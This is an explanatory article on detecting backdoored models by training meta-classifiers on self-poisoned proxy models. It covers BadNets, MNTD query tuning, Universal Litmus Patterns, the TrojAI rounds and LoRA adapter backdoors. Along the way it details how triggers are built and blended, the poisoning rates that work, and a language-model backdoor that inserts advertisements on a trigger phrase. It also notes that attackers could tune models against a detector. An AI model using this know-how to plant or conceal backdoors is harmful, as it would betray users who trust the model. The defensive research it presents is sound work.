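# Training backdoor detectors on deliberately poisoned proxy models, and whether they transfer to unseen attacks

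## What it means to learn a backdoor detector from models you poisoned yourself

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has trained or edited into a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Without the trigger the model works normally, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. One way to look for backdoors is to train many models, poison about half of them on purpose, and fit a classifier to distinguish the two groups. The defender can then run that classifier on a model from someone else. It is hard to know whether the classifier will still work if an attacker poisoned that model with a trigger and a method the defender may never have thought of.

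The standard example of a backdoor comes from *BadNets* (2017), in which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a network to find traffic signs in photographs from a car-mounted camera and classify them as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. They then trained a second network of the same kind, adding altered photographs in which a stop sign had a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note on it and was labelled "speed limit". On unaltered photographs, the second network recognised 87.8% of stop signs, against 89.7% for the first. With the yellow square in place, it labelled 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network labelled the sign in their photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

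Someone checking this network before putting it in a car would probably pass it. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for the version trained without a backdoor. The only noticeable drop was on speed-limit signs, from 88.3% to 82.9%, but a buyer has no clean version to compare it with. Even a large test set of ordinary photographs would not trigger the backdoor, because none of them contain the yellow square.

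The 90.3% in this example is the attack success rate: the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoored model does what the attacker wanted. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that carry the trigger and the attacker's label. On a simpler task, recognising handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues found that a poisoning rate of 10% was enough. Other attackers have needed far less. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme called TrojAI, cite high success at rates as low as 0.005%. (They write "trojan" where others write "backdoor"; the two words mean the same thing.)

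A trigger can be something other than a sticker. The *TrojAI* page from IARPA, which ran the programme, gives the example of a classifier that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their fatigues. An attacker has trained it to classify anyone with a military patch as a civilian. The trigger must be rare in normal use, or the model would misbehave often enough for people to notice.

### The buyer's problem

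Backdoor detection matters when one party makes a model and another has to decide whether to trust it. Gu and colleagues describe two versions of this situation. In one, the user sends a specification to a company that trains the model and returns its parameters. In the other, the user downloads a ready-made model and adapts it to a new task. Adapting a model does not reliably remove a backdoor. When Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored US traffic-sign network on Swedish signs, it classified 74.9% of clean images correctly and 61.6% of images with the trigger. A network without a backdoor, retrained the same way, lost only two and a half points when the trigger appeared.

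The attacker can do almost anything, including poisoning the data, changing the training procedure and even setting parameters by hand, as long as the finished model passes the buyer's accuracy check. The defender has the model but usually not its training data. Reese and colleagues say this is why TrojAI concentrated on finished models. Many organisations get their models from vendors or public repositories, or adapt somebody else's, and have little or no view of the original training.

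A defender with white-box access to a model has its structure and all its parameters, while one with black-box access can only send it inputs and see the outputs. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) assumes these outputs include the model's probability for every class, which some commercial services don't provide.

The defender wants to know whether the model as a whole is backdoored. Two other tasks are also called backdoor detection. One is searching a training set for poisoned examples, which Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, distinguish from flagging a corrupted model after training. A buyer who doesn't have the training set can't do this search, and it finds nothing if the attacker changed the parameters directly. The other task is screening inputs one at a time as they reach a deployed model,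 which adds work for every input. Xu and colleagues conclude that inspecting the model is the most generally applicable of the three. They were proposing a model inspector themselves, but their argument seems right for the buyer's situation.

Reese and colleagues point out that a network that keeps misclassifying one category may have a backdoor or may just be badly trained, and it can be hard to tell which. Networks without backdoors also have adversarial examples, which are inputs someone crafts after training to make them fail, and an adversarial patch can look a lot like a trigger. False positives were a major problem throughout TrojAI. Whether a model is backdoored therefore depends partly on what someone did while making it, which can't be determined from its behaviour alone. A method for recovering facts about how a model was made already existed.

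### Classifying models instead of images

To build the detector, you first train a collection of models, some on poisoned data and some on clean data, and record which are which. You then turn each model into a list of numbers, called its features, and train an ordinary classifier on those lists.

The defender has models f₁, …, fₘ with labels b₁, …, bₘ, where 1 means "yes" and 0 means "no", and a function F that turns a model into features. In the third step, the defender trains a classifier g to minimize the sum of L(g(F(fᵢ)), bᵢ) over all m models, where L penalizes predictions far from the true label. For a new model f, the answer is g(F(f)). The classifier g is usually called a meta-classifier because its inputs describe other models. The models f₁ to fₘ are proxy models (many papers say "shadow models"), and f is the inspected model.

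Ateniese, Felici and colleagues (2013), in *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones*, devised this method to find out what a company could learn about a competitor's training data from the competitor's finished product. In one experiment, they trained some speech recognisers on people who spoke English with an Indian accent and others on people with different accents. They then fitted a decision tree to the means and variances that each recogniser stores for each speech sound. When the tree assigned a speech sound to an Indian-trained recogniser, it was right 75% of the time. Using only the five sounds that best separated the accents raised this to 95%. In a second experiment, with 70 classifiers of network traffic, the meta-classifier could tell with similar precision whether the training data had included traffic to Google. Accent and Google traffic had both affected the models' parameters,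 even though neither appeared in the training labels.

These experiments assumed that the investigator has full access to the inspected model and knows what learning algorithm produced it. The researchers had no legal permission to take apart a commercial product, so they tested their meta-classifier only on models they had trained themselves. This limit was there from the beginning, and it matters a good deal for backdoors. The researchers also acknowledge that they used strongly biased training sets, which would probably make for poor products.

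The technique became known as property inference, and *Inference Attacks* (2024), a survey of the field, traces it to Ateniese and colleagues. It did not carry over easily to neural networks, partly because the neurons in a layer have no natural order. Swapping two of them, along with their connections, changes the list of parameters but not what the network computes. Ten neurons can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and each separately trained proxy will most likely end up with a different order. *Lessons Learned* (2022) explains that Karan Ganju and colleagues addressed this in 2018 with a meta-classifier that treats each layer as an unordered set of neurons.

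In 2019 two groups used the same approach to predict whether a model had a backdoor, instead of predicting the accent. Xu and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the 2018 paper, formed one group. Kolouri, Saha and colleagues formed the other, and for *Universal Litmus Patterns* (2019) they trained around 2,000 networks for each of four image datasets, half of them with backdoors. Both groups used the models' outputs on a fixed set of inputs as features, so the order of the neurons didn't matter.

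There was some reason to expect that backdoors would leave a mark too. In their backdoored digit recognisers, Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters that seemed only to recognise the trigger. They saw no such filters in their traffic-sign networks, but they found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active only when the trigger was present. However, they found those neurons by comparing the network's activity with and without the trigger. A defender doesn't know the trigger, so they can't make that comparison and have to hope that a meta-classifier can detect the backdoor some other way.

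Backdoors are also harder to detect than accents. Kolouri and colleagues note that the networks to classify may differ in depth and size, so there is no obvious common way to describe them in numbers, and that the backdoors differ too. An Indian accent is a single property that the investigator knows in advance. A backdoor's trigger can be a sticker, a faint pattern blended over the whole image, or a colour filter. The backdoor can send every triggered input to one class or shift each class to the next, so that a 3 becomes a 4. The defender has to produce backdoored models without knowing which of these the attacker chose. Xu and colleagues deal with this by drawing their proxies' attack settings at random from a broad family.

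The meta-classifier gives each model a score, and the AUC (area under the curve) is the usual measure of how well those scores separate backdoored models from benign ones. It is the chance that a randomly drawn backdoored model scores higher than a randomly drawn benign one. Suppose two backdoored models score 0.9 and 0.4, and three benign models score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The backdoored model scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUC is about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.0. The AUC measures only the ranking, not the errors at a particular threshold. If the defender flags everything above 0.5 in this example, they catch one of the two backdoored models and wrongly flag one of the three benign ones.

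The main alternative, trigger inversion, needs no labelled models. The defender searches the inspected model for an input pattern that reliably forces bad behaviour. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues find, for each class, the smallest change that would make the model assign any image to that class. If one class needs a far smaller change than the others, that suggests a backdoor. A person can then examine the change as a guess at the trigger, whereas a learned detector gives only a score. Kolouri and colleagues object that the search is slow, because the defender does not know which classes the attacker picked and may have to try every pair (90 for the ten digits). They add that it requires a strong prior idea of what triggers look like, since benign networks also have small changes that flip their answers. Training proxies moves most of the computation to the beginning, so each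 later inspection is fast. The defender still needs a prior idea of the attack, and expresses it by choosing which backdoors to put in the proxies.

### What has to hold

A learned detector's score tells the defender something about a stranger's model only if five things are true, at least roughly.

1. Backdoors leave a shared trace. Different backdoors change a model's parameters or outputs in some common way, and the chosen features pick it up.
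2. The proxy attacks cover the real ones. Whatever the attacker did to the inspected model is among the things the defender did to the proxies, or is close enough to leave a similar trace.
3. The defender has suitable data. Proxies for a task need examples of that task, and Xu and colleagues assume a small clean set with no overlap with the inspected model's own training data.
4. The proxies resemble the inspected model in architecture and training. Otherwise the meta-classifier may respond to differences that have nothing to do with backdoors.
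5. The attacker does not train against the detector. Someone with a copy of it could try adjusting a backdoored model until its score looked benign.

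## Building the benign and backdoored proxy models

A defender has to plant different backdoors in hundreds or thousands of proxy models, as an attacker would. Xu and colleagues automated this for their detector, Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD). They wrote one formula that can express many kinds of trigger, and a program randomly chooses its settings for each new proxy.

### Drawing backdoors at random

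The formula turns a clean input x into a triggered input x′:

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·((1 − a)·t + a·x)

For an image, x is a grid of pixel values, and the formula applies to each pixel separately. The mask m is 1 where the trigger goes and 0 everywhere else, so it sets the trigger's shape and position. The pattern t contains the trigger's pixel values. The transparency a sets how much of the original image shows through the trigger, from 0 (none) to 1 (all, which would make the trigger invisible). The program also changes the image's label to the class the attacker wants, called the target label.

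Suppose a dark pixel has x = 0.2, where 0 is black and 1 is white, and the trigger has t = 0.9 at that spot. If the pixel lies outside the mask, m is 0 and the pixel stays at 0.2. If it lies inside the mask and a is 0, x′ is 0.9, like a sticker pasted over the image. If a is 0.8 instead, x′ is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34, so the pixel gets only a little lighter. An attacker can blend a faint trigger like this over a whole picture and still leave it recognisable.

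For each backdoored image classifier, the program draws five things:

- **Mask.** One time in five, the trigger covers the whole image. Otherwise it is a square, two to five pixels wide, at a random position.
- **Pattern.** Every pixel of the trigger gets a random brightness.
- **Transparency.** Whole-image triggers get a value between 0.8 and 0.95. A quarter of the squares are opaque, and the rest get a value between 0.5 and 0.8.
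- **Target label.** Each class is equally likely.
- **Poisoning rate.** The program draws a number p between 5% and 50%.

With these odds, about 20% of the backdoored proxies have an opaque square, 20% have a faint pattern over the whole image, and 60% have a see-through square. The same formula works for sound recordings and electricity readings, where the mask selects a stretch of time. It doesn't work for text, so for film reviews the program inserts a random phrase of one or two words.

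Xu and colleagues assume that the defender has only 2% of the original training data. For MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, that is 1,200 images. If p is 5%, the program picks 60 of them, copies each one, adds the trigger and the target label to the copies, and trains a network on the originals and copies together. If p is 50%, it makes 600 copies, so a third of the final 1,800 images carry the trigger. The program trains each benign proxy on the 1,200 originals alone, so benign proxies differ only in their random starting parameters.

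The formula leaves out many attacks, such as those that use a colour filter over the whole image or a trigger that works only on stop signs. Every sampled backdoor sends all triggered inputs to a single class and gets into the model through poisoned data. Xu and colleagues acknowledge the gaps and suggest that defenders add new kinds of attack to the mix as they appear. They also tested their detector on several attacks from outside the mix.

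### How many proxies, and how good they have to be

Xu and colleagues trained 2,048 benign and 2,048 backdoored proxies for each task. Each MNIST proxy took about 12 seconds to train on one graphics card, and the meta-classifier took another 125 seconds, so the whole job took about 14 hours. Checking a model then took less than 3 milliseconds, while Neural Cleanse, the trigger-inversion method, needed 57 seconds per model on the same task. The proxies therefore save computing time only if the defender inspects more than about 860 digit classifiers. This approach may suit someone who runs a model marketplace, but it's a lot of work for a buyer with one model to check.

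The MNIST detector was already useful with only 128 proxies of each kind, and it kept improving as the researchers added more. By the same arithmetic, those 256 proxies take less than an hour to train, which lowers the break-even point to about 56 models. For networks that tell dogs from cats, which are larger than the tiny digit classifiers, Xu and colleagues cut the number to 64 proxies per architecture to save time.

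The proxies train on so little data that they can be much less accurate than the models they stand in for. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the benign proxies reached 39% accuracy, against 61% for the benign inspected models. On spoken commands, the figures were 66% and 83%. The proxies' low accuracy seems to have done little harm to the detector, whose AUC was 0.92 for pasted triggers and 0.95 for blended ones on CIFAR-10, and above 0.99 on the spoken commands. The detector did worst on film reviews (0.89), where the proxies came closest to the inspected models in accuracy, at 73% against 75%, but the tasks differ in too many ways to conclude much from that comparison.

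In these tests, however, the proxies and the inspected models had a lot in common. The same researchers trained both, using the same architecture for each task and the same basic attack formula. They made sure that no proxy had exactly the same attack settings as an inspected model, so the detector faced new triggers, but these were of the same general kind as the ones it had trained on. A model from an unknown source could differ in all of these respects at once.

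### Why benign models alone are not enough

A defender could avoid guessing at attacks by training only benign proxies and flagging any model that looks unlike them. Xu and colleagues tried this too. They used a one-class classifier, which learns a boundary around the examples it has seen and treats anything outside as suspicious. These are the AUCs for the two approaches:

| Task and trigger | Benign proxies only | Benign and backdoored proxies |
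|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, pasted | 0.62 | above 0.99 |
| Handwritten digits, blended | 0.50 or less | above 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, pasted | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, blended | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| Spoken commands, pasted | 0.87 | above 0.99 |
| Spoken commands, blended | 0.86 | above 0.99 |
| Electricity use, pasted | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Electricity use, blended | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |
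| Film reviews, inserted words | 0.50 or less | 0.89 |

Benign proxies alone were enough on the electricity data, where the models distinguish households from small businesses, but they were close to useless on digits and film reviews. The results also depended on the attack. For digit classifiers, the benign-only detector reached 0.97 when the backdoor shifted each digit to the next one, but 0.50 or less when the attacker had retrained a finished model without access to its training data. It also scored 0.50 or less in two other tests on CIFAR-10. A defender could not know in advance whether the method would work for their task and the attack they faced.

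Xu and colleagues left the explanation for future work. One possibility is that the inspected models, including the benign ones, all look unusual to a detector trained only on proxies. The inspected digit classifiers had trained on 30,000 images, 25 times as many as the proxies. Without backdoored examples, the detector can't distinguish unfamiliar features caused by a backdoor from those caused by better training. If it trains on both benign and backdoored examples, it can learn which features separate them and ignore the rest.

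### Keeping other differences out

A meta-classifier will use any difference between the two groups of proxies, even one unrelated to backdoors. If the backdoored proxies are less accurate, or come from a different version of the training software, the detector could separate the proxies perfectly and be useless on anyone else's model. MNTD's recipe introduces such a difference by adding triggered copies to the original images, so the backdoored proxies train on 5% to 50% more images than the benign ones. It isn't clear that this affected the results. A defender could avoid the difference by replacing the copied images with their triggered versions, or by adding the same number of unaltered copies to the benign training sets.

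The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and other test teams faced this problem on a larger scale in TrojAI, where they built a new set of models for each round of the programme. They released some models with labels, which competing teams could use as proxies, and kept the rest for testing. Reese and colleagues count 19,264 models in 27 sets, and about half of the models are backdoored. They range from networks with a few small layers to language models with nine billion parameters.

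For the early rounds, NIST varied almost everything about the models. The second round's set, *image-classification-aug2020*, has 1,104 classifiers of invented traffic signs. They use more than twenty architectures, and each classifier has between 5 and 25 classes. Some triggers are coloured polygons on the sign, and others are Instagram-style filters over the whole image. A backdoor may affect one, two or all classes, at poisoning rates from 1% to 50%. The amount of rain and fog also varies, as do the street scenes behind the signs. When benign and backdoored models share this variety, a detector can't do well by recognising one architecture or one kind of weather.

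Some of the variation mattered less than NIST had expected. In its first-round dataset, *image-classification-jun2020*, NIST varied the trigger size (around 6% or 20% of the sign), the poisoning rate (around 10% or 50%) and the architecture (one of three). None of these factors correlated strongly with the size of the detection errors. This was only one round, with simple polygon triggers, but it suggests that a defender doesn't need to train thousands of proxies to cover a fine grid of trigger sizes.

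#### Checking that each backdoor works

Poisoning the training data doesn't always produce a backdoored model. *The TrojAI Software Framework* (Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley, 2020) describes an open-source tool that trains such models in bulk and measures each one's accuracy on clean test data, attack success rate, and accuracy on clean examples from the classes under attack. The last measurement can reveal that a model has started to mislabel those classes even without the trigger, which average accuracy might hide.

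Karra and colleagues used the tool to train 2,160 digit classifiers with a backdoor that turns a 4 into a 5. They trained 15 models for each combination of settings and kept those that scored at least 95% on both clean and triggered data. With one trigger, a small pattern like a flipped Greek lambda, 14 or 15 of every 15 models passed at a 50% poisoning rate if the pattern was always upright and in the same place. When its position varied, 13 or 14 passed at a 5% rate but only 2 at 50%, probably because the more heavily poisoned networks could no longer reliably tell ordinary 4s from triggered ones.

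If the defender discards every proxy that falls below the pass mark, the remaining set will contain very few heavily poisoned models with moving triggers, even if the program drew many of them. The defender can fix this by counting the remaining proxies for each setting and training replacements where there are too few.

Very light poisoning has its own problem. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) studies LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change a language model's behaviour.

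*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* reports that 25 poisoned examples, or 4.2% of the training data, were enough to give a model with 1.5 billion parameters a backdoor that worked every time. When between about 2.7% and 4.5% of the data was poisoned, success depended heavily on the random seed. Two proxies in that range that differ only in their seed can therefore end up one with a working backdoor and one without, so the defender has to test each proxy before labelling it.

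Software bugs can also cause wrong labels. One in TrojAI's first round produced four models that were labeled "poisoned" but had no trigger in their training data. NIST told participants that two were in the training set and two in the test set. Four mislabeled models out of more than a thousand won't ruin a detector, but measuring the attack success rate would have exposed them.

The test teams trained far more models than they released. Reese and colleagues list 28,235 leftover models, over 15,000 of them from a single round on text sentiment classification. According to NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025), some had failed the release criteria for accuracy or attack success and others were extras, so the number of leftovers isn't a failure rate. A defender should still expect to train more proxies than they use.

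#### Ordinary mistakes and harmless triggers

High accuracy also matters because misclassification can be mistaken for a backdoor. Reese and colleagues call it a significant confounder, and the test teams tried to reduce it by making every model as accurate as they could. The classifiers in the first three rounds all had accuracy above 99%. Even so, many of the programme's false alarms came from ordinary errors, and the competing teams had to build filters to remove them.

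This creates some tension with MNTD, whose proxies were often poor classifiers. It probably matters most that the benign and backdoored proxies have similar accuracy. If both groups average 39%, the detector can't use accuracy to tell them apart. High accuracy also helps when the detector looks for suspicious errors, because there are fewer innocent ones.

The test teams also added triggers to training images in which the triggers were supposed to have no effect. Suppose a red triangle should make the network label class 2 signs as class 3. If the triangle appears only in images labelled class 3, the network may learn that red triangles mean class 3. So the teams put the triangle on signs from other classes and kept the correct labels. The network then had to learn that the triangle changes the answer only on class 2. Other triggers worked only in a particular position or colour, and the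 teams trained those networks on wrongly placed or wrongly coloured versions too.

NIST's *object-detection-feb2023* extends this to benign models. In that round, some clean models also had triggers in their training images, but the triggers didn't affect the labels. This is a useful control because a network trained on many red triangles may develop neurons that respond to them, whether or not it has a backdoor. If only the backdoored proxies were trained on triangles, a detector can succeed by finding those neurons. When some benign proxies were trained on them as well, the detector has to find a sign of the false labels instead.

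Adversarial examples cause a similar confusion. For the third round, NIST's *image-classification-dec2020*, the designers reduced but did not eliminate this confusion by adding adversarial training, in which the network trains on inputs altered to fool it, together with their correct labels. They altered 10% or 30% of the training batches, at three strengths. Reese and colleagues explain that this increases the difference between weaknesses an attacker has trained into a model and weaknesses that were there anyway.

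This kind of cleaning up can lead to false positives. A benign model from an unknown source may be inaccurate and easy to fool, because nobody held it to NIST's standards. A detector trained only on accurate, robust benign models might mistake those faults for signs of a backdoor. It therefore seems sensible to include some mediocre benign proxies, as long as there are equally mediocre backdoored ones.

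#### Backdoors that are too easy to find, or impossible to use

Defenders sometimes insert backdoors in a way that leaves a trace a more careful attacker would avoid. In an early language-model round, the test teams trained models to give a fixed response to a fixed phrase, such as "mercury laboratory thermometer". The models memorised the phrase so well that "mercury" alone made them produce the other two words. Reese and colleagues say this made the backdoors very easy to detect. A detector trained to look for memorised phrases would have done well in that round but might have missed subtler backdoors.

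The teams therefore kept fixed trigger phrases but used another language model to write varied responses with a common theme. One backdoored model answered the user's question correctly and then advertised an invented product. It produced new advertisements that suited the question, so it had learned a general behaviour instead of a script.

Proxies can also contain triggers that no attacker could use. In a round on malicious PDF files, the classifiers read 135 numbers describing each file, such as its page count. Changing these numbers at random could produce a description of a file that can't exist, so the teams kept only altered examples that they could turn back into valid PDFs. They made a similar improvement for agents that play a game of crossing a grid while avoiding lava. At first, the trigger was a change to the numbers the agent received, which an attacker could make only by tampering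 with the connection between sensor and network. Later, the trigger was a cross of five lava squares in the grid itself. Such a cross can occur naturally, though rarely, and an attacker could arrange one without touching the agent.

### Starting from one parent or from scratch

Researchers can train a proxy from scratch, starting with random parameters, or fine-tune it from an already trained model, called its parent. Reese and colleagues report that detection was significantly easier when all the models in a set had the same parent.

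Fine-tuning usually changes parameters only slightly. If a parameter is 0.500 in the parent, it might be 0.502 in one benign proxy, 0.499 in another and 0.509 in a backdoored one. Subtracting the parent's value leaves 0.002, −0.001 and 0.009, and the backdoored proxy stands out. If the defender trains the three models from scratch, the same position might contain 0.31, −0.44 and 0.08. These values are largely unrelated because each training run reaches a different solution with the neurons in a different order, and there is no parent to subtract.

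*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a simple detector that computes a weighted sum of selected parameters. Subtracting the parent model's parameters made the detector more robust on fine-tuned models, especially when combined with rescaling each model's parameters. On models trained from scratch, the basic detector sometimes did barely better than guessing. Sorting the parameters in each block by size, which removes the effect of neuron order, improved it dramatically on these models but made results slightly worse on fine-tuned ones. This fits the explanation that models fine-tuned from the same parent keep their neurons in matching positions, and that those positions carry useful information.

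A LoRA adapter needs no subtraction, because it contains only the change to the parent. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) computed 20 numbers from each adapter's weights and trained a simple classifier on them. It separated benign from poisoned adapters with 100% accuracy on adapters it hadn't seen, for three parent models. This result comes from the setting most favourable to the detector, in which the defender has the parent and can compare every adapter with it.

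This setting is sometimes realistic. In one attack that TrojAI considered, someone downloads a popular model, fine-tunes a backdoor into it and uploads it again under a similar name. A defender who knows the parent model should fine-tune proxies from it. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* likewise recommends calibrating weight-based checks separately for each parent.

 

A detector built this way may fail if the attacker trained the inspected model from scratch or from an unknown parent, even if it did well on its own proxies. Where possible, the TrojAI test teams trained from scratch to get a harder and more varied set of models. They used fine-tuning for object detection and for all the language models, which would have taken too much computing power to train from scratch. Reese and colleagues found that trigger inversion worked better on models trained from scratch,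 while methods that read the weights did better on fine-tuned ones, so a benchmark's designers can unintentionally favour one type of method through their choice of training.

### Checklist for building a proxy set

| Choice | What speaks for it | Sign that it has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Draw attack settings at random from wide ranges | The attacker's settings are unknown, and benign proxies alone often fail | The detector misses most proxies with one type of trigger while catching the others |
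| Start with about 128 proxies of each kind and add more | Small sets already worked for digit classifiers and cost far less | Accuracy on held-out proxies is still climbing when the training runs stop |
| Test every backdoored proxy for clean accuracy and attack success | Poisoning sometimes fails, and bugs can produce false labels | Some "backdoored" proxies ignore their trigger, or one attack setting has almost no survivors |
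| Match accuracy and amount of training data across the two groups | Either difference could give the answer away | A classifier that sees only accuracy or training-set size can separate the groups |
| Put harmless triggers in both benign and backdoored proxies | The detector should respond to false labels, not to the presence of a pattern | It flags benign models that have merely seen the pattern |
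| Use adversarial training on some proxies in both groups | Clean networks have weaknesses that resemble backdoors | The benign models it flags are mostly the ones that are easiest to fool |
| Vary how the backdoor behaves, and use triggers an attacker could deploy | Memorised phrases and impossible inputs make detection look easier than it is | Accuracy drops sharply when the same trigger causes a subtler behaviour |
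| Fine-tune from the inspected model's parent if it is known; otherwise use several parents or train from scratch | A shared parent removes much of the variation between models | Accuracy falls towards guessing on models from a parent that the detector hasn't seen |

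## Detectors that read a model's answers to chosen queries

The defender needs the same set of measurements from every proxy, whatever its architecture. A model's outputs are the easiest to get. The defender picks a few inputs, called the query set, runs every model on them and records the answers.

MNTD uses ten queries. A digit classifier answers each one with ten probabilities, one per digit, so ten queries give 100 numbers. In general, k queries to a model with c classes give k × c numbers. If x₁ to xₖ are the queries, the feature function F joins the answers end to end:

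F(f) = [f(x₁), f(x₂), …, f(xₖ)]

The meta-classifier g is a small two-layer neural network that turns these numbers into one score. Xu and colleagues found that the exact number of queries made little difference.

The detector can accept models of any depth, because a network with fifty layers gives as many numbers as one with four, but it needs a fixed number of classes. A meta-classifier with 100 inputs can't take the output of a German traffic sign classifier, which has 43 classes and would give 430 numbers. NIST's second-round models, which have 5 to 25 classes, would not fit either without some extra step. Xu and colleagues train a separate detector for each task.

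### Tuning the queries

The simplest query set is random noise, but noise is very unlikely to contain the trigger. Because an attacker trains a backdoored model to agree with benign ones on ordinary inputs, differences between the models' answers will mostly come from chance variation between training runs.

Kolouri and colleagues tried this as a baseline. With one noise image as the query, they got an AUC of 0.94 on handwritten digits, which surprised them. With ten images, the AUC on the digits fell to 0.86, perhaps because the classifier had more irrelevant numbers to overfit. On three harder datasets, the AUC was between 0.50 and 0.68, however many noise images they used.

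Xu and colleagues instead adjust the queries until the answers are useful. They call this query tuning, and it resembles a technique that Seong Joon Oh and colleagues had published in 2018 for working out the structure of a black-box model. It goes like this:

1. Fill each query with random noise.
2. Feed the queries to the proxies and the proxies' answers to the meta-classifier, then compare the resulting scores with the true labels.
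3. For every pixel of every query, compute how the total error would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Do the same for every parameter of the meta-classifier.
4. Move all of these values a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and go back to step 2.

The proxies stay as they are throughout. In symbols, the procedure looks for the queries x₁, …, xₖ and the meta-classifier parameters θ that minimize

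Σᵢ L(g(F(fᵢ); θ), bᵢ)

where fᵢ is a proxy, bᵢ is its label and L is the penalty for a wrong score. An untuned detector minimizes the same sum but can change only θ.

Step 3 backpropagates the error through the meta-classifier and then through each proxy to the pixels of the query images. This requires the proxies' parameters, which the defender has because they trained the proxies. To check someone else's model, the defender sends it the ten tuned images, collects the probabilities it returns and runs the meta-classifier on them. This check needs no gradient from the inspected model, so black-box access is enough.

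Tuning made a large difference. Without it, Xu and colleagues' AUC scores dropped by as much as 30% in the worst case.

The tuned digit queries contained small local patterns, while queries tuned on benign proxies alone looked more like whole digits. The researchers suspect that the local patterns appeared because most of their backdoored proxies had small square triggers. If so, the queries reflect the defender's guess about the attack, and a defender who trained proxies with other triggers would get different queries.

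The method needs a change for text, because a word can't be adjusted in small steps the way a pixel's brightness can. The film-review models first convert each word into a list of 300 numbers, called an embedding. Xu and colleagues tune these numbers and feed them to the model in place of words. This requires access to the model's embedding layer, so their film-review detector isn't fully black-box.

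### MNTD on familiar attacks

To test the detector, Xu and colleagues trained 256 benign models for each task and 256 backdoored models for each type of trigger. The detector's average AUC was above 0.97. The proxies had backdoors of the same broad family as those in the test models, so this result is close to the best case for the method.

The researchers compared MNTD with four other detectors. Neural Cleanse, the trigger-inversion method, also judges whole models. Activation Clustering looks for a suspicious cluster among the training examples of each class, using the network's internal activity. Spectral Signatures gives each training example a score for how unusual it is. STRIP blends an input with clean ones and suspects a trigger if the model remains confident about the mixture. The AUCs for pasted triggers were:

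| Task | MNTD | Neural Cleanse | Activation Clustering | Spectral Signatures | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | above 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Spoken commands | above 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.50 or less | 0.90 |
| Electricity use | 0.98 | not applicable | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.50 or less |
| Film reviews | 0.89 | not applicable | 0.88 | 0.96 | not applicable |

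This table makes MNTD look better than it should. Spectral Signatures and STRIP were never meant to judge whole models, so Xu and colleagues averaged each method's scores over the training set to get a score for each model. They say that a direct comparison is unfair. They also re-implemented the rival methods, so the original versions might have scored differently.

Spectral Signatures beat MNTD on film reviews, but it needs the training data, which a buyer usually doesn't have. Neural Cleanse is the most relevant rival for a buyer. It can't handle the electricity and film-review models because it looks for one class that stands out from the rest, and those models have only two classes. It also had no labelled examples, while MNTD learned from thousands of models with similar backdoors. Part of MNTD's lead therefore comes from training on similar backdoors, examples of which a defender facing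 an unknown attacker may not have.

### Universal Litmus Patterns

Kolouri and colleagues independently developed nearly the same idea and called their queries Universal Litmus Patterns. They tested their method on networks that differed from MNTD's in several ways.

The researchers drew 20 small triggers by hand, each five pixels wide (seven for the largest images). They put ten in the networks used to train the detector and kept the other ten for testing. Each backdoor worked on a single class, so a trigger might turn a 4 into a 7 but have no effect on other digits. By default, half of the images in the poisoning mix carried the trigger. The researchers checked that the backdoored networks were about as accurate as the clean ones and that the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

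- **Handwritten digits:** 900 clean and 900 backdoored networks, with the trigger in one of the four corners.
- **CIFAR-10:** 500 clean and 500 backdoored networks, also with corner triggers.
- **German traffic signs:** 1,000 clean and 1,000 backdoored networks for each of two architectures, with the trigger somewhere on the sign, like a sticker.
- **Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes:** 1,000 clean and 1,000 backdoored networks, with the trigger anywhere in the image.

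The detector feeds M patterns to a network with K classes and joins the output logits into a list of M × K numbers. Logits are the raw class scores that a network computes before converting them to probabilities. A one-layer classifier then uses the list to label the network clean or poisoned. As in MNTD, training adjusts the patterns and the classifier together by gradient descent through the networks.

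Kolouri and colleagues add a penalty on sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, which keeps the patterns smooth. They also use dropout, which switches off random parts of the networks during training. They hoped this would make the patterns depend less on any one architecture.

They tried one, five and ten patterns. The table below gives the AUCs. VGG and ResNet are two families of image network, and the last column shows results for the researchers' own variant of Neural Cleanse.

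| Dataset and architecture | 1 pattern | 5 patterns | 10 patterns | 10 noise images | Neural Cleanse variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, VGG-like | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-like | 0.68 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Traffic signs, VGG-like | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-like | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.58 | not reported |
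| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-like | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.54 | not reported |

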